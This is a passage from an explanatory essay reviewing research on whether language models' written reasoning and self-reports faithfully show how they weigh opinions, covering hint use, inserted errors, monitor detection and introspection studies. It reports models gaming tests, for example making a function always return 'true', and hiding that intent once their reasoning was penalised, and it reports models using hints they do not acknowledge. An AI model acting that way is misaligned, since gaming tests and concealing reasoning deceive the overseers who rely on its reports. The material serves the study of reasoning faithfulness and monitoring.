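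Their most useful experiment separates the two routes. Let *x* be the original prompt and *x*ₕ the same prompt with a hint, and let *c* and *c*ₕ be the reasoning the model writes for each. If *p*(*x*, *c*) is the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt and some reasoning, then

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

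For example, suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 40%, a direct effect of 30 percentage points. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present raises it from 10% to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and question set, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The professor's opinion had therefore influenced what the models wrote, which in turn had influenced the answer. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger varied with the combination of model and question set.

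This is a good reason to think that reasoning can affect the answer even when it leaves out the hint. It is less useful for learning how a model weighed opinions. The model may write down arguments that affect its answer, but choose them because of an opinion it doesn't mention. The user would see the arguments but couldn't tell from them how much the professor's opinion counted.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model was much more likely to acknowledge the professor's hint at least once in 16 answers that followed it than in a single answer. For Gemma, the chance reached almost 90%. They take the increase as evidence that lack of space explains much of the omission, but repeated attempts would produce such an increase anyway. A model that mentioned the hint 13% of the time would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. Users also normally read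 only one answer. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden metadata or a mark beside the correct option.

### Text that continues after the answer is settled

A model may also settle on its answer early and keep writing as though it were undecided. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using three methods at successive points in each chain of thought. The researchers cut off the text and made the model answer at once, used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and had another language model read the text so far and name the answer if the reasoning had already indicated one.

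On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods often identified the final answer at the start, long before the reader could. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the text got longer. A score of zero means the two rose at the same rate.

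| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA (harder science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference between easy and hard questions was therefore much clearer for DeepSeek than for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping DeepSeek as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%. On MMLU, DeepSeek then used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy.

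On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. DeepSeek then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. But on a question about the programming language Python, DeepSeek first leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version, and the probe's prediction changed when DeepSeek wrote about the difference between versions.

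Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative. That may be too harsh, since someone who is sure of an answer can still sensibly check the alternatives, even if checking rarely changes the answer. The reading model was also told to give no answer until the text indicated one, so it would be late to recognise the answer of any cautious writer. Still, the experiment shows that a long, balanced discussion is poor evidence that the model was undecided when it began.

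Changes of direction in the text were more informative. Reconsideration, backtracking and stated realisations appeared about half as often per step in DeepSeek's responses when the probe was highly confident throughout. But they didn't consistently come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to tell when the model's answer changed.

### Errors, deletions and decisive steps

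Early answering shows when the answer becomes predictable. Researchers can edit the written reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes into it. According to Young's summary, how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026) ran a more detailed version of the inserted-error test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They began with 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several written steps. They changed one step, for example by altering a number in a calculation or inserting a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer.

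| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of error differed between the first row and the others, so Jia and Mu ran a further comparison. Misleading statements inserted into the school mathematics problems caused wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered more than the form of the error. The figure for the difficult reasoning tasks may be somewhat too high, because human annotators thought some of the wrong answers in one group were unrelated to the inserted error.

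Within MMLU, Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology but 53.7% in "global facts", although the format was the same. Recalling a fact doesn't require a long calculation, so the text seems to have influenced Gemma there because the model was unsure of the answer. It is probably also unsure when it answers a contested question, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Inserting an error into the reasoning tests whether text can change an answer, but it doesn't show that the model's own text did. The result also depends on reasoning training, since errors spread much less in a DeepSeek model that had it.

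Deleting a step has the opposite weakness, because the answer can stay the same even if the model used that step in the original run. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 after someone removes "144 = 12 × 12" from its explanation of the square root of 144. They point out that models often have several ways to reach the same answer and can use another when one is blocked.

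Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) avoid editing the text in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They rerun the model many times from a point just before a step and from a point just after it. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

advantage = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step).

While solving a geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark made no difference to its chance of reaching its final answer. The second, about the coordinates of a particular point, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. It is not obvious from the wording which remark mattered.

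Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps in mathematical reasoning. Only about 2% of the steps clearly changed the chance of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. The best untrained judge did better than guessing, but scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. A user who reads a sensible chain of thought is probably no better than these judges at identifying a decisive sentence.

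A step can have an advantage of zero and still be required. If the model would write some version of the step in every rerun, its chance of reaching the answer is already high before the step and stays high afterwards. The measure is therefore better at identifying surprising steps than routine but essential ones.

### When the model has to write to reach the answer

Despite these reasons to doubt written reasoning, there is a strong argument that it must be informative on some tasks. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive operations in the pass that produces each token. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains that some problems need more successive operations as they get larger, and eventually more than any fixed number of layers can provide. Writing removes this limit because the model can record an intermediate result and use it in later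 passes. If a task needs too many successive operations for one pass, part of the computation has to go through the written text.

The evaluation organisation METR tested this argument in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles, such as a note in a computer program that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR first measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing out any reasoning.

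When a clue was too complex for a model to use without writing, the reasoning almost always contained the main steps of working it out or a statement that the model was using a clue. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 runs, and those might be labelling errors. This standard is looser than Chen's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. A model that writes out the calculation passes METR's standard even if it attributes the clue to a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard, even on complex clues.

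METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect clue use from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without showing it the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs in which the tested model had solved the problem without using the clue. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the tested model didn't need to write about it. Written reasoning can therefore reveal an influence that the model doesn't acknowledge.

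This last result probably doesn't apply to opinions. The mathematics problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a proper derivation would look suspicious. A forecast of 30%, by contrast, looks equally reasonable whether the model worked it out or copied it from an expert. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may have made them more open about using them. However, the results held up when METR encouraged the models to hide their reasoning.

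*Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) summarises a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues, which found that chains of thought are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds the qualification that showing a model relies on its text for a hard task doesn't prove that it relies on nothing else, or that it has written down all the relevant computation.

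Another objection is that a model might need the extra tokens but not their meaning. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models, particularly specially trained ones, solved some algorithmic problems better after adding meaningless dots. Each dot gives the model another pass through its layers. Other models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The written text can therefore be necessary without showing how the model reached its answer. METR accepts that reasoning isn't guaranteed to be readable, but found that it was readable in its own experiments.

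Barez and colleagues go further and argue that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation. They call a chain of thought causal if changing its steps would change the answer, and faithful if it also includes everything relevant. Even when a model solves a problem step by step, the text may leave out part of the computation, as with the sum of 36 and 59. They also cite cases where a model wrote a wrong intermediate result, such as 16 for the length of a triangle's side, and later used the correct value of 13 without noting the change.

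The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought gives partial insight if it affects the answer but is incomplete, and METR agrees that models leave things out of it. But METR wants to use the text to detect whether a model is doing something in particular, such as using a clue or planning sabotage, while Barez and colleagues want an account of how the model reached a decision. Asking how a model weighed several opinions is closer to the second purpose.

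### Written reasoning about contested opinions

Judging from experiments on other tasks, a model probably doesn't need written steps to reach a rough probability. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) analyzed earlier research and found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, largely because it helped models carry out calculations. A model that reads forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60% can very likely produce "about 30%" in the few passes it takes to write the number. Its written reasoning might still describe the weighing accurately, but we can't conclude that it does on the grounds that the model needed those steps.

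For a long calculation, the written steps can be good evidence of how the model got from the inputs to the result. Suppose a user supplies twelve forecasts with unequal weights and asks for the logarithmic pool to one decimal place. Without a calculator, the model would probably have to write out intermediate results, such as the weighted log-odds of each forecast, and a mistake in one of them should carry through to the answer.

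Even so, the written steps might not explain their inputs. If the user leaves the choice of weights to the model, it can write "0.5 for the third expert" without a long computation and without giving a reason. It might also choose weights that lead to a figure it was already likely to give, as Opus may have done in 2024 when two changes to its calculation almost cancelled out.

Du and colleagues ran a test closer to this situation, on moral judgement. They gave 100 accounts of personal conduct that a community had strongly judged to be wrong to Qwen3-1.7B, with and without a cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong. The model judged the writer not in the wrong 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. The share of responses containing at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it.

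In most of the responses with the cue, the supplied opinion had made the answer predictable before the reasoning began, and even sentences that mentioned the opinion made no measurable difference. The model is very small, and it faced one opinion rather than several that disagreed. The reruns also included fresh reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the model needed no reasoning. But it does give a reason not to assume that a model's discussion of an opinion is how the model weighed it.

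Similarly, more reasoning barely changed the estimates in Kauk's survey of models' forecasts of existential risk, as one would expect if the models could produce them without writing. But the "global facts" result suggests that the text can still matter, because an unsure model can follow what it has just written even if it didn't need to write it. So on a contested question, the written reasoning could affect the answer a lot, a little or not at all, and we can't tell which from how good the reasoning seems.

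### Training pressure and unwritten reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by rewarding or penalising what it contains. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which a model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and openly wrote that it would. For example, it made a function always return "true" because the tests checked only that. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to leave them out and went on cheating.

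Omissions like this can also arise when training doesn't penalize the written reasoning. Young notes that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting hints was rewarded, the models used the hints more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. Similarly, a developer who rewarded only balanced, well-argued discussions of AI risk might get better discussions without changing how the model arrives at the number it gives.

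More capable models also need to write less. Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answer earlier in the reasoning of larger DeepSeek models than in that of the smallest. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining. Their study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business publication Инк, it found that newer systems increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps. The causes include greater ability, model design and the wish to save computing costs. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can compute for longer before each token of their reasoning.

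These changes shrink the set of tasks to which the necessity argument applies, though they don't refute it. METR's clues were complex for the models of 2025, but a newer model might work out some of them without writing out the steps. Models may one day do the twelve-forecast calculation that way too. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to oversee through their written reasoning.

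Finally, the text on a user's screen may not be the chain of thought. On Google's developer forum, users complained in a thread titled *Massive Regression* that AI Studio had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with what appeared to be a summary. A summary can leave out the sentence in which the model acknowledged an influence. Final answers can leave it out too. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed them.

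## Can a model report afterwards how it weighed things?

A user who gets a probability from a chat model can ask how the model arrived at it, and the model will nearly always give an account. The account comes too late to have influenced the number, so it is informative only if the model has some access to what produced the number. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it has none. A request for an explanation runs the model again, and this run also produces text by predicting one token after another. Sarkar reasons that if the model can't draw on the parameters and activations that produced its answer, its explanation can't reflect them. Requesting the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference.

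Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. They can still be useful, since arguments for and against an answer help a user evaluate it regardless of its cause. Sarkar would like chatbots to offer such arguments with a disclaimer that they don't explain how the model produced the answer.

### What a model can look back at

Some information about the first run is available in the second, contrary to the argument's assumption. While writing an explanation, a model can use attention to draw on the activations at every earlier position in the conversation, including the one from which it produced the number. Those activations are the same as before, because each depends only on the text up to its position. One example is Gemma's stored confidence, which a later request could retrieve.

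This access is limited because attention at each layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached that layer. If a 60-layer model works out the influence of an expert's opinion at layer 55, only the last few layers at a later position can read the result and turn it into words. The model must also have learned to look up such information and describe it correctly. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because developers usually can't check an explanation against the activations.

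*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared the information in a model's activations with what the model could report. The researchers gave their main model, OLMo 3 32B, nine numbered sentences, added a large disturbance to its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. Early in pretraining, a probe at the last token identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

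The information was easy to read from the model's activations long before the model learned to report it. Even after it learned to, its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers added the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0. A stronger disturbance left a trace even in untrained networks with random parameters. A probe could still identify the sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens, about twice the rate of guessing. Traces of earlier processing can therefore reach later tokens without training, but a model has to learn to report them. These disturbances were at least four times as large as a typical activation, so they should be much easier to notice than the ordinary effect of reading somebody's forecast.

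### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known case of a wrong report comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). This is the source of Barez and colleagues' example of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model follows two paths at once. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95.

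When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach, adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The sum of 6 and 9 did play a part, as the model said, but the paths the researchers had traced involve no carrying. They found the same paths when they analysed the conversation in which the model gave this account.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the model's parameters until its sums came out right, using whatever method worked. The model learned to explain addition from training text in which people described their own method. Nothing in this process forces the model's explanation to match its calculation.

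The researchers found the paths with attribution graphs. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model's network. Its 30 million features are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. The researchers then removed the minor connections, grouped similar features and tested the resulting account on the original model by suppressing or swapping features. In one test, the model was completing a journal citation whose year should have been 1995. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the year to 1998.

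The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they don't explain why it attended to one part of a prompt more than another. This would be a serious gap in a study of opinions, because how much the model attends to each expert may be a large part of the weighing.

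The same method showed the model building a justification backwards from the user's answer. The prompt asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't compute this cosine directly. The graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 and giving about 0.8 as the cosine, so that its written steps would lead to the user's answer. Opus may have done something similar in its 2024 calculations, but nobody traced them. An answer can also shape a later judgment, as when the Llama verdicts changed to fit an altered answer.

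### Accurate reports from common sense

People also give wrong accounts of their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions with a theory of what usually causes a choice like theirs. If the theory is right, the report is accurate, but an outside observer could have given the same report.

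This makes accurate reports from a model hard to interpret. A model that names price as its main reason for choosing a hotel may be right only because price usually matters and its training text contains many explanations of how people chose hotels. A model's claim that it carried the 1 when adding is the same kind of report, but in that case the usual explanation is wrong.

Two studies show how accurate models' reports are without special training. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four fairly small models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on all four. The model gave its choice and named the attribute that mattered most.

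Freedman and Toni then estimated the effective weights by fitting a logistic regression to the models' choices. This method treats the log-odds of choosing an option as a weighted sum of the differences in attributes. The estimated weights correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named had the largest estimated effect only 61.0% of the time.

Near-ties account for some of the disagreement, because naming either of two almost equal attributes would be fair. Disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two attributes and 11% in the quarter with the largest gap. In 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the estimated one, the researchers removed each from the prompt in turn. Removing the estimated attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named one, so the models'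 choices were a better guide to their reasons than their reports were.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested eight versions and settings of larger models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Each model read a client's profile with 18 fields, recommended one of 13 financial advisers and ranked the three fields that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one field at a time and counted how often the recommendation changed. The models' rankings of the three fields had an average correlation of only 0.35 with this measure of influence. In 57.6% of responses, at least one field the model hadn't named had more influence than the weakest of the three it had named.

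These figures probably somewhat understate the reports' accuracy. The researchers tested each change only three times, so many fields tied, and ties keep even a perfect ranking from scoring 1. The strongest of 15 unnamed fields will also sometimes appear more influential than the weakest of three named ones by chance. Across the 18 fields, however, how often the models named a field correlated at 0.90 with its average influence. The models could apparently report which kinds of information matter in general much better than which had mattered for a particular client. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this, although averaging also removes noise.

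GPT-5.4 left out influential fields less often when it reasoned before answering. In a second test, the researchers masked all the fields except one and checked whether the model still recommended the same adviser. By this measure, it left out a more influential field in 76% of its responses without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the fields did not improve as steadily.

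### Weights that nobody could guess

To rule out common sense, an experimenter has to give the model weights that common sense wouldn't suggest. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each with a different kind of product to choose. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. Each product had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. An option's score was

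score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale, and the character always chose the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth's weights were 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. If one condo was ahead by 0.5 on floor area and 0.6 on ceiling height, and the two were otherwise equal, it would win by 40 − 24 = 16 points. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

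The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices for the characters and estimated the weights the models were using, again by logistic regression. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models more pairs of products and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They told the models not to reveal a choice, so the models couldn't work out their weights by looking back at their choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character.

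In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. In a third, they added 100 new characters choosing new kinds of product, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had not been trained on these characters' choices, so they used their native weights, the ones they would have used anyway.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
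|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, as reported by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, could hardly guess the weights. The fine-tuned models' accuracy must therefore have come from what they had learned, even though nobody had taught them to report it. After training on reports, they came close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues could find for people, a correlation of about 0.80.

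### How much a correlation of 0.7 tells a user

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. At 0.54, GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights, and at 0.71 for about half. A correlation can also be used to estimate how often the report would put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order. If the reported and actual weights followed a bell curve, this would happen about 68% of the time at 0.54 and about 75% of the time at 0.71, compared with 50% for guessing.

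A correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale. Suppose a model's effective weights for three experts are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and it reports 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. The correlation is 1, but the report more than doubles the first expert's weight and understates the third's by about a quarter. A user who relied on it would think the model had weighed the experts much more evenly than it did.

The models may also have done better than the correlations suggest, because the regression only estimates the actual weights. If its estimates correlated with the true weights at 0.9, even a perfect report would score only 0.9. But each reported weight was an average of ten answers, so a user who asks once will get a noisier answer.

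The improvement for native weights is the most relevant result for ordinary use, but common sense could explain more of it because nobody randomised those weights. A model could guess what Jean Valjean would want when choosing the cereal and make the same guess when reporting the weights. The training may have helped it use the scale from −100 to 100 correctly without improving its access to its own weights. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

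### A learned fact or an observed process

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the random weights prevented guessing, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision in real time. This is easy to imagine because the prompts began "Imagine you are Macbeth". A model could have learned that this Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and repeated it when asked, much as it would a fact about the play.

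The distinction matters whenever weights vary. People who say they usually trust doctors may be right about that but wrong about why they took a particular pill. Kawada and Kellis found that the prior weight differed greatly between subjects, so a stored fact about how a model usually treats other people's answers could be badly wrong for a particular question.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for, and it must come from a representation of those states, not directly from the states. Their example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size, which could be very accurate without monitoring anything.

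Some well-known evidence for introspection looks weak by this standard. In one kind of experiment, researchers calculate labels from a model's activations, give the model labeled examples, and have it predict the labels of new inputs. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When they derived labels unrelated to the input's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

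In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to the activations of Claude models, which could sometimes detect the change. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models and added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported this as tampering with their activations too. They still couldn't tell the two apart when given both as possible answers. They may have detected only that something was unusual, which would not show how much an expert's forecast had counted.

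A 2024 result from Felix Binder and colleagues bears more directly on weights. They trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models did, even when those models had been trained on its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the lack of a similar advantage in models' judgments about language, and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

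A model that can predict its own answers could indirectly reveal the effective weight it gives an expert's opinion. It could predict its estimate if the expert said 20% and if the expert said 40%, and the difference would show the expert's influence. But Binder's team acknowledged that a model might make such predictions by working out its response internally and then describing it. The predictions would then show what the model would answer but not why, and the user could learn the same thing by running both prompts.

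*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Singh et al., 2026) follows Lindsey in listing four criteria for introspection, which together are stricter than a user needs. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. The state's influence on the report must stay inside the model instead of passing through text the model has already written, and the report must come from the model's representation of its own state. Someone who wants to know how much an expert's opinion counted needs a report that is accurate and grounded, so that it stays accurate when the weighting changes. Whether the model also represents its own states matters more for debates about self-awareness.

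### Testing whether reports are grounded

A model can learn to report its internal values accurately without basing the reports on those values. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report very simple internal quantities, such as the activation of a single unit. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the unit's value, the reports often did not change to match, especially for units in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other things that correlated with it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

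The remedy was to also change the values during training and reward the models for reporting the new ones. This made the reports follow the changed values much better and improved reports on unaltered values too, particularly for unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not carry over to units or layers outside the training. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models only on correct reports, so some of the improvement they found could be causal bypass. To find out, someone would have to alter a model's weights after the training and see whether its reports changed too.

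To look for grounding in another way, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared the parts of the network that produce choices with those that produce reports. They repeated the experiment with fictional characters on the Qwen3 models, training them on choices but not on reports. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the random weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its actual weights at only 0.25. Later, long after the model had learned to choose, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

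The researchers removed the fine-tuning from groups of layers to see what had changed. They found that the learned preferences were five or six layers earlier in the model that reported accurately. Qwen3-14B's reports were poor when they trained all 40 of its layers, but markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of a model that put things into words can only use preferences stored early enough. This fits with how attention works, since information that a token receives at an early layer can still be used in many later layers.

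They then built 32 pairs of models, each trained on a further character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task this restored. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components to recover the same share.

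This greatly weakens the objection about stored facts. If the same stored preference produces both the model's choice and its report, the report is grounded in what the model acts on, even if the model doesn't monitor itself. An accurate report based on a separate copy of that fact would be less reliable, because the preference might change without the copy changing.

The evidence is still limited. The similarity scores varied widely and overlapped, so the method can tell groups of models apart but can't certify an individual model. All the accurate reporters in the pairs started from the later point in training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier point, so some of the difference in similarity could come from the longer training itself. A few accurate models had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may report correctly through an ungrounded mechanism.

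### From product attributes to people's opinions

A model can weigh an expert's forecast as well as a condo's ceiling height, so it could plausibly learn to report both kinds of weight. But Macbeth's weights were the same in every choice, whereas the weight of an opinion can depend on its source, on the other opinions and on the order in which the model reads them. A model might give the second expert a weight of 0.4 in one prompt and a different weight in the next, so it couldn't report both weights correctly from a single stored fact about that expert.

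There is also a familiar account of how a sensible person weighs opinions, which is to listen to experts, be wary of extreme claims and give some weight to everyone who is informed. A model can give this account however it weighed the opinions, just as Claude could describe carrying the 1. The characters' weights were random, so a model had no familiar account of them to repeat.

A model can correctly report how much weight it gave a source without giving the real reason. Bajaj and Tiganj found that the label on a group of sources mattered more than the size of the group, and they offer two explanations. Models may have learned to treat an expert's view as strong evidence, or they may have learned to comply with cues to defer. In both cases, a model could truthfully report that it gave the experts more weight. But if it was only complying with a cue and cited their expertise as its reason,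 that reason would be a justification added afterwards.

It is hard to find published tests that ask models to report how much weight they gave to people's opinions, but Plunkett and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could invent five forecasters, assign each a random weight, and fine-tune a model on probabilities that combine the forecasts using those weights. They could then ask the model for the weights in a separate conversation. To test whether its reports depend on the weights it actually uses, they could train the model to give one forecaster less weight, without describing the change in words, and see whether the reports changed accordingly.

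That would cover only opinions the experimenters supply. If the user in 2024 had asked Sonnet how much Yudkowsky's views counted, Sonnet could have given a figure, but nobody had an effective weight to check it against.

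## What can be read from a model's internal activity?

Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of asking it how it weighed opinions. Probes estimate a quantity chosen in advance, such as confidence, from those activations. Researchers who don't know what to look for need a tool that produces words, and Anthropic published two in 2026. One lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. The other uses a language model trained to describe the activation in sentences.

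### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how small changes to a model's activations in a middle layer would affect its later output. If a pattern of activation tends to make the model more likely to say "spider", now or later, across many unrelated texts, it counts as the J-lens pattern for "spider".

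Let *h* be the list of activations at one position in one layer. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in *h* would change each number in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The resulting table of rates of change is called a Jacobian. Averaging these tables over many positions in a thousand texts gives a single table *J* for the layer. To read an activation, they calculate

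word scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and *W* is its usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Sorting the scores produces a list of words.

The method averages over many texts because an activation's effect in a single text depends partly on that text's content. Over a thousand texts, these text-specific effects mostly cancel out, leaving the model's general disposition to say the word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why this average is close to the best possible linear readout and how nonlinear processing makes it deviate.

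*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, includes a small demonstration on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt mentioned "the animal that spins webs" without naming it. An older method, which applies the model's last step directly to the middle layers without the table *J*, showed "spider" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The list then shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws".

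### Swapping one concept for another

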